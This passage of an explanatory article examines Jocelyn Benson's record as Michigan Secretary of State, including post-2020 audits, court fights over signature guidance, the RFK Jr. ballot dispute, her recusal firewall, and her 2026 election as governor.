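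- In Antrim County, a Republican area where a clerk's mistake had briefly put Biden ahead in the unofficial results, officials counted every presidential vote by hand. The margin moved by 12 votes.
- Most of the rest were procedural audits of individual precincts and absentee counting boards. Clerks and state staff went through the records and ballots to see whether local officials had followed the rules, and recounted at least one race.

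The first two are strong evidence that the machines counted correctly, because they relied on paper ballots rather than the machines' own records. None of the three tested whether clerks had been right to accept the signatures on absentee envelopes. The state's Auditor General, whose office is independent of Benson's, later reviewed the voter list and the audit procedures. The auditors found few duplicate or dead voters on the list and called the procedures "sufficient" to ensure election integrity, but recommended updating the list more regularly and overseeing the clerks who conduct audits more closely. Benson's department agreed to both recommendations.

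### The signature guidance

Clerks compare the signature on an absentee application or ballot envelope with the one on file. In 2020 the law required them to reject signatures that did not "agree sufficiently" but did not define the phrase. A strict clerk could reject a real voter's signature because the voter's handwriting had changed. Priorities USA, a Democratic group, had sued Benson over such rejections in 2019.

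On 6 October 2020 Benson sent clerks standards for checking voters' signatures. Clerks had to begin by presuming that a signature was genuine. They were to accept it if it had "any redeeming qualities", such as a similar flourish, and to question it only if it differed from the one on file in "multiple, significant and obvious respects". Benson had also asked for voters to be notified of a rejected signature and given a chance to fix it, and a law requiring this took effect the same day.

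Allegan County clerk Robert Genetski and the Michigan Republican Party sued. On 9 March 2021, Judge Christopher Murray of the Michigan Court of Claims held the standards invalid in his *Opinion and Order Granting Summary Disposition in Part to Plaintiffs*. A Michigan agency may explain the law informally, but to set a binding standard of general application it must go through formal rule-making, which includes public comment and review by legislators. Benson's lawyers argued that the document was an instruction that election law allowed her to issue. Murray answered that it told clerks what they "must" do, and that it did more than explain the law because it included a presumption that appeared nowhere in the law.

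Having found the procedure unlawful, Murray did not decide whether the presumption itself violated election law, but he wrote that its legality was "not apparent". He did not find that clerks had counted any invalid ballots in 2020, and Genetski had not alleged that the guidance made him accept a signature he thought was false. The plaintiffs conceded that their claim about the November election was moot. Murray also rejected Genetski's demand for an audit of signatures, because the constitution gives voters a right to an audit of election *results* and the law leaves the method to the Secretary.

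Benson then began the formal process, and her draft rule contained the same presumption. After strong public opposition, she agreed to a legislative committee's proposal to remove it, and the rules took effect in December 2022. A year later, her department put an "initial presumption of validity" into a new guidance manual. In the Michigan Court of Claims' *Opinion and Order Granting Partial Declaratory Relief* (2024), Judge Christopher Yates decided the question that Murray had left open. He held that any such presumption was unlawful because the constitution calls for a comparison of signatures without favoring either answer. He wrote that withdrawing the language from the rule "speaks volumes" about what the defendants understood the law to allow.

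Yates upheld another of her rules, which requires clerks to consider innocent explanations for a mismatch, such as a shaking hand or a hurried signature. By then, state law allowed clerks to reject only signatures that differed in "significant and obvious respects" and required them to resolve slight differences in the voter's favor. Much of the leniency Benson wanted in 2020 had therefore become law through the proper process, which makes the presumption less important in practice and her decision to bring it back harder to defend.

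The signature case was one of several defeats of this kind. Republican plaintiffs, in a *Complaint* (2024), listed three rulings that Benson had violated the rule-making law. One concerned her attempt to ban the open carrying of guns at polling places in 2020. Another concerned her restrictions on election challengers, who watch the voting and counting for parties and other groups. A judge struck down those restrictions weeks before the 2022 election, and she appealed. In the cases she lost, she had tried to impose binding requirements without the formal process, whereas in the case she won, about mailing applications, she had sent voters a form they were free to ignore.

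### Thirty minutes at the branch office

Bridge Michigan found that waits at many branches before the pandemic were the longest in years. Benson had conceded a few months into the job that her guarantee would take time, and blamed a "broken system".

During the pandemic, Benson moved the state's 131 branches to appointments. Lawmakers had postponed the deadlines for renewing licenses and registrations, so a backlog built up, and people in the larger metropolitan areas waited months for a slot. Benson extended hours and added appointments. In April 2021 she announced that the appointment system would be permanent, a decision that Republicans and some Democrats disliked. The branches later accepted walk-ins by assigning them appointments on arrival, and by 2022 she said that a quarter of each day's slots were open to them.

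In 2022, according to her department, a typical branch visit took less than 20 minutes, and customers handled 60% of transactions online or at self-service kiosks, up from 28% in 2018. Some of the kiosks were in grocery stores, as she had proposed in 2010. The Legislature had also approved license plates valid for several years, another of her old ideas.

The 20-minute figure covers the time a customer spends in the branch but not the days or weeks before the appointment, so it does not establish Benson's claim to Bridge Michigan that "in many ways, we have eliminated the wait." Beau LaFave, a Republican state representative who had sought his party's nomination for her job, said it was still hard to renew a license promptly. The shift to online services is better evidence of improvement, since someone who renews a registration at home needs no appointment. But Benson said 70% of the business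 still done in branches was transferring vehicle titles, which Michigan did not yet offer online.

### Forged petitions

In 2022 a candidate for governor needed 15,000 valid signatures to enter the Republican primary. That May, the Bureau of Elections reported that 36 circulators had submitted fraudulent petition sheets. It estimated that ten sets of petitions contained at least 68,000 invalid signatures. Five of the ten Republicans running for governor fell below the minimum, including James Craig, a former Detroit police chief, and Perry Johnson, a businessman. The Bureau said it had no evidence that the candidates knew of the fraud.

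In the 2004 drive that Benson's 2007 article examined, circulators had lied to people to get genuine signatures. This time, circulators had forged the signatures, which Bureau staff could detect from the sheets themselves, for instance when the same handwriting ran down a page. The staff checked a sample of the suspect circulators' signatures against the voter file and then threw out all of those circulators' sheets. Lawyers for the candidates argued that the Bureau should have compared every signature before rejecting it. The objection was serious because a forger's sheet may include some genuine signatures, and Johnson was only about 1,200 short.

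One of the five, Michael Brown, withdrew before the Board of State Canvassers met on 26 May. The Board split 2–2 along party lines on the other four, as the Republicans were unwilling to disqualify them. The tie kept them off the ballot, and the state courts refused to overturn the result. Benson had no vote on this decision either, although the Bureau whose report the Democrats accepted was part of her department.

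### Re-election

Her opponent that year was Kristina Karamo, a Republican activist and educator who had challenged the 2020 results and had Trump's endorsement. Karamo called Benson an "authoritarian" and accused her administration, without proof, of criminal activity in the 2020 election. She also pointed to the court rulings, saying of the one on challengers that Benson "can't follow the law". Johnson endorsed Karamo.

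Benson won on 8 November 2022 with 2,467,859 votes (55.9%) to her opponent's 1,852,510 (41.9%). Her margin was the largest of any statewide candidate in Michigan that year. This time the Board of State Canvassers certified the results unanimously, according to Michigan Public's *Board of State Canvassers certifies Michigan election results* (2022). She carried nine of the state's 13 congressional districts, including two that elected Republicans to Congress the same day. One of the two was the district of John James, whom she would face for governor four years later. She won it 58% to 40%.

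## How did she go from a second term to governor-elect?

Benson began her second term on 1 January 2023 as a nationally known defender of the 2020 election result. The year before, she had received the John F. Kennedy Profile in Courage Award for "her work in protecting democracy", according to the Michigan Department of State's *Jocelyn Benson sworn in for second term as Michigan Secretary of State* (2023). On 6 January 2023, the second anniversary of the attack on the U.S. Capitol, President Biden gave her the Presidential Citizens Medal.

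### Who belongs on a presidential ballot

Later in 2023, activists asked election officials around the country to keep Donald Trump off the 2024 ballot. They relied on Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars from office people who swore to support the Constitution and then engaged in insurrection. Benson argued in the *Washington Post* that September that courts, not secretaries of state, should decide Trump's eligibility. Michigan's courts left him on the primary ballot. Maine's secretary of state, Shenna Bellows, ruled him ineligible in December, under a state law that required her to hear such challenges. In March 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court held that states, including their courts, could not enforce Section 3 against candidates for federal office.

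In 2024, Benson had to decide whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr. could withdraw from Michigan's presidential ballot. The small Natural Law Party had nominated him in April, but on 23 August he suspended his campaign, endorsed Trump and asked Michigan and other closely contested states to omit his name. Benson refused, saying he had missed the deadline for minor-party candidates to withdraw. Her decision invited suspicion because she had endorsed Kamala Harris that year, and Kennedy's name might draw votes from Trump.

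On 6 September, the last day for sending county clerks the list of candidates, the Michigan Court of Appeals ordered her to remove Kennedy. She sent a list without him and appealed. Three days later the Michigan Supreme Court ruled for her, and she sent a new list that included him.

Kennedy then sued in federal court and lost at every stage. On 27 September a panel of the Sixth Circuit held, 2 to 1, that he could not relitigate a question the state's highest court had settled, according to Michigan Public's *Federal appeals court rejects RFK Jr.'s bid to be removed from Michigan* (2024). The full court declined to rehear the case on 16 October. Its order, *Robert F. Kennedy, Jr. v. Jocelyn Benson* (2024), has an attached statement by Judge David McKeague, who had dissented from the panel's decision. He wrote that Benson had "manipulated the presidential ballot in Michigan". Her critics quote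 this accusation, but it was not a ruling, and McKeague, as a senior judge, had no vote on the rehearing. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2024) shows that it also turned Kennedy down on 29 October, with Justice Neil Gorsuch dissenting.

McKeague's legal argument is stronger than his accusation. He pointed out that the Michigan Supreme Court had refused to order Kennedy's removal but had not told Benson to restore him. She had changed the list after the statutory deadline, and her lawyers had justified the change differently in different courts. Judges Amul Thapar and Chad Readler, who unlike McKeague had votes, also thought she had broken state law. The judges in the majority relied mainly on other grounds. Judge Eric Clay wrote that Kennedy had already had his day in court and that reprinting millions of ballots would cause chaos. Judge Richard Griffin thought it was too late to intervene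 "irrespective of the correctness" of her decision. The federal courts let the decision stand without deciding whether she had complied with the deadline.

The evidence of a partisan motive is weak. McKeague inferred one from the shifting explanations, but Wisconsin's highest court also kept Kennedy on the ballot, and Kennedy was suing at the same time to get on the ballot in New York. Trump won Michigan with Kennedy still on the ballot.

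During this term Benson also sought laws against political deception using artificial intelligence (AI), such as a fake recording of a candidate. She wanted to require advertisers to disclose their use of AI and to penalize people who used it to mislead voters. Michigan enacted both measures in late 2023. One law requires a notice on political ads generated entirely or substantially by AI. Another makes it a crime, within 90 days of an election, to knowingly distribute AI-made media that falsely depicts someone in order to deceive voters and harm a candidate, unless a label discloses the manipulation. The laws give honest campaigns a clear rule but are harder to enforce against anonymous or foreign producers.

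### Running for governor

Term limits barred Benson from a third term as Secretary, and she announced her campaign for governor in January 2025. She held a press conference about the campaign in the lobby of the state building that houses her department. Michigan law forbids officials to use public resources for a campaign. The Secretary normally enforces that law, so complaints against the Secretary go to the attorney general. The office of Attorney General Dana Nessel, also a Democrat, found that the press conference had violated the law but did not fine Benson.

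Her husband's job raised a second concern. Ryan Friedrichs works for Related Companies, the real-estate firm founded by Stephen Ross, whom Benson had once advised on philanthropy. An affiliate of the firm is developing a large AI data center in Saline Township, near Ann Arbor. Data centers need a lot of power, and Michigan's governor appoints the commission that regulates electric utilities. Friedrichs promised to recuse himself, which may keep him out of his employer's dealings with the state, but Benson as governor could still make decisions that affect the company.

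Benson easily won the Democratic primary on 4 August 2026. She had far more money and better polling than her opponent, Genesee County Sheriff Chris Swanson. The Associated Press called the race at 9 p.m., with about 16% of the vote counted and Benson at nearly 85% (Schuster, 2026, *Jocelyn Benson wins Michigan Democratic governor primary*). The Republicans nominated Congressman John James.

### The firewall

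Benson continued to run the department that would help administer the election throughout the campaign. This was lawful and had precedents in both parties. Her Republican predecessor, Ruth Johnson, had won a state Senate seat while serving as Secretary of State, and Benson had run for re-election in 2022.

On 6 May 2026 she published a letter to the Board of State Canvassers describing a firewall policy. She would recuse herself from seven procedures where they could affect the governor's race and delegate them to Jonathan Brater, the director of elections. The Michigan Department of State listed the procedures, and Bridge Michigan described how the recusals would work:

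- **Affidavits of identity.** Candidates file these forms to run. Benson would not hear of a disqualification until staff had finished the review and notified the candidate.
- **Petition review.** She would see staff reports on signatures only once they were public.
- **Recount petitions.** Staff would not tell her about a request until the Board had received it.
- **Post-election audits.** She would see results only after staff had completed and shared the reports.
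- **Declaratory rulings.** Brater would issue these formal answers to questions about how the law applies, including questions about campaign finance.
- **Campaign-finance complaints.** Brater would decide them, and Benson would take no part in discussions with her staff or the attorney general's office.
- **Supervision of local officials.** The state has sometimes stripped unfit officials of their election duties. Brater would make any such decision without consulting her.

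The last three transferred decisions to Brater. The first four mostly controlled what Benson knew and when, because the Board already ruled on petitions, and audits cannot change a certified result. Withholding information still matters because an official who learns early that a rival's petition is in trouble could pressure her staff or alert her campaign.

Benson remained chief elections officer and kept the final say on election policy. She would also continue to encourage people to vote and to resist what she called federal overreach, including attempts to obtain voters' private data. The federal government was suing her over access to Michigan's voter file, and the Sixth Circuit declined to rehear the case in August 2026, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *United States v. Benson* (2026). The policy added no safeguard for issuing certificates of election, because neither she nor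 her staff could legally challenge results that the Board had certified.

Her power over policy was the largest gap in the firewall. An instruction to clerks, such as her 2020 guidance on signatures, applies to every race on the ballot, including any race the Secretary is running in. Her official messages to voters could also keep her name in front of them during the campaign.

The Election Reformers Network, a nonprofit that promotes impartial election administration, advised Benson on her recusal policy. It describes itself as nonpartisan, though Bridge Michigan noted reports of left-of-center funding ties. The group wrote in *Secretary Benson Publishes Precedent-Setting Firewall Policy in Partnership with ERN* (2026) that no secretary of state had previously established a comprehensive, public recusal policy. It had also supported a new Utah law that requires the state's chief election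 official to review conflicts of interest. Michigan had no such requirement, so Benson's policy was voluntary and she could have withdrawn it.

Her department said the review of the policy began in December 2025, while Bridge Michigan reported in May that her office had been working on it since September. Both dates are before the Republican demands of April 2026, so those demands did not start the process. But she published the policy more than 15 months after entering the race, and after candidates had begun filing their petitions.

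### The Republican case

Perry Johnson, who had missed the 2022 ballot because of forged signatures, was running for governor again. When he filed his new petition in April, he suggested that the federal government validate the signatures. He later wrote that Benson "must recuse herself from overseeing this election." Aric Nesbitt, another Republican candidate, asked the U.S. Department of Justice to oversee the primary and general elections. Benson's office replied that the federal government had no legal authority to run Michigan's elections.

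By August, her critics had a more specific complaint. Americans for Citizen Voting had submitted 709,841 signatures in March for a constitutional amendment requiring voters to prove their citizenship. The petition needed 446,198 valid signatures. Bureau staff judged it by a random sample of 1,000, of which at least 629 had to be valid. In a court filing, Americans for Citizen Voting (2026) said the first check had found well over 629 valid signatures in the sample. After an opposing group challenged some signatures, staff rejected another 80, leaving 612. In all, staff threw out nearly 100 because the handwriting did not seem to match the state's voter file. The campaign asked to see the file, but the Bureau refused and told it to get sworn statements from the signers instead.

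The Board took up the petition on 24 August in a meeting that lasted nearly seven hours, according to Dailey's *Board of State Canvassers deadlocks on citizens-only voting measure* (2026). By the end, the shortfall had narrowed from 17 signatures to three, and the campaign offered more than enough sworn statements to cover it. Richard Houskamp, the Board's Republican chair, wanted to accept them. The two Democrats objected that the statements had missed a 48-hour deadline and that the Board had already applied this rule to block other challenges, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan voter ID question narrowly misses ballot, lawsuit likely* (2026). The Board split 2–2, which kept the amendment off the ballot. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the U.S. Supreme Court declined to take the case and that, hours later, the Michigan Supreme Court ended the campaign's last chance.

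Dickson, who calls the measure Citizens Only Voting, contrasted its treatment with that of Michigan Money Out of Politics. Democrats favored that proposal, which would ban political contributions from companies such as the state's big utilities. Its organizers filed in late May, and the Board approved it by late July, with Houskamp voting in favor, while the citizenship campaign had been waiting since March. In its reply to the U.S. Supreme Court, Americans for Citizen Voting (2026) complained that officials had taken five and a half months to review 1,000 signatures.

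The delay is the strongest part of this argument, because it left the campaign little time to find signers or go to court. But the delay may have an innocent explanation. Money Out of Politics proposed an ordinary law, and Michigan's constitution gives the Legislature 40 session days to consider such a proposal before voters do, so there was reason to check it sooner. The campaign also has a fair complaint about the sworn statements, because the Bureau had told it to collect them.

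Chance in the sampling explains the narrow result better than bias does. In a sample of 1,000, chance typically moves the number of valid signatures by about 15 in either direction. This sample fell only three short, so another random sample might have passed. None of this shows that Benson intervened. The Board, not her department, cast the deciding votes, and the amendment could have affected her own race only indirectly, for example by drawing more Republicans to the polls.

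### The replies, and what recusal leaves in place

Houskamp had rejected the broader charge in the spring. "Secretary Benson's nowhere near those signatures," he told Bridge Michigan, adding that she had not attended a Board meeting in his four years as a member. His opinion is more credible because he is a Republican who later sided with the citizenship campaign. But he was describing only her personal involvement in checking signatures, not her broader influence over the department.

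Chris Thomas, the director of elections for 36 years under secretaries of both parties, thought candidates were using the issue to "take shots at their opponents". He laughed at the idea of federal supervision. "Everyone has a boss," he conceded, but he said secretaries had avoided serious conflicts by leaving election work to civil servants. He was open to arguments for a different system if critics could describe one.

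*Guardrails For The Guardians* (2020), an Election Reformers Network study of chief election officials in 40 states from 2000 to 2020, supports both Thomas's defense and part of the Republican complaint. Voters elect the official in a partisan race in 33 of those states, and the governor or legislature appoints the official in the other seven. The study found that the vast majority of these officials had run elections fairly but some had tried to influence results, and that giving the job to partisans appeared to damage voters' trust. It found no other democracy that chooses its most senior election officials this way. These findings support changing the office itself, whereas Johnson and Nesbitt proposed transferring one Democrat's duties to an administration that Republicans controlled.

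Recusal and the firewall could limit what Benson knew and decided, but they could not make Brater independent of her. He ran a bureau in her department, and he and his staff knew which result would help her, as Dickson emphasized. Civil-service rules give employees some protection from political pressure, and term limits required Benson to leave the department in January whether she won or lost. But if she won, she would lead the whole executive branch, so her subordinates still had reasons to want to please her.

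### The election and the transition

Benson defeated James by nearly 11 percentage points, and Democrats also won full control of the Legislature, according to The Mining Journal's *Jocelyn Benson beats John James in Michigan governor's race* (2026). Her victory goes against Chapin's view that being Secretary of State was a poor route to higher office, though she ran in a good year for her party.

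More than 4.8 million people voted, a record for a midterm election in Michigan. At that turnout, an 11-point margin is roughly half a million votes, far more than a ruling on a complaint or a petition could plausibly explain. The Board unanimously certified the results on 23 November, although some members of the public questioned the election's integrity, according to *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifies midterm election results* (CBS News, 2026). Benson's deputy, Aghogho Edevbie, spoke for the department in the Michigan Secretary of State's announcement, *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifies record-breaking 2026 General Election* (2026), which did not quote Benson. Candidates had two more days to request a recount, and none had done so by that afternoon, according to *Michigan certifies November election results after record-breaking turnout* (Jackson, 2026). The Bureau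 and local clerks still had to carry out the post-election audits.

Benson announced her transition leaders the day after the election. They included Dan Kildee, a former congressman, and Jim Ananich, a former Democratic leader in the state Senate (Flint. Daily., *Governor-Elect Jocelyn Benson Announces Leadership Transition Team, Including Two Flint Ties*, 2026). By the end of November, some Democrats were objecting to team members' corporate ties (McNamara, *Benson transition team draws criticism for members' ties to corporate interests*, 2026). They accused the team of ignoring voters, who had just voted by a wide margin for a proposal to reduce corporate influence in Michigan politics. Benson had said on the night of the primary that Michigan deserved a governor who answers to "the people, not corporations".
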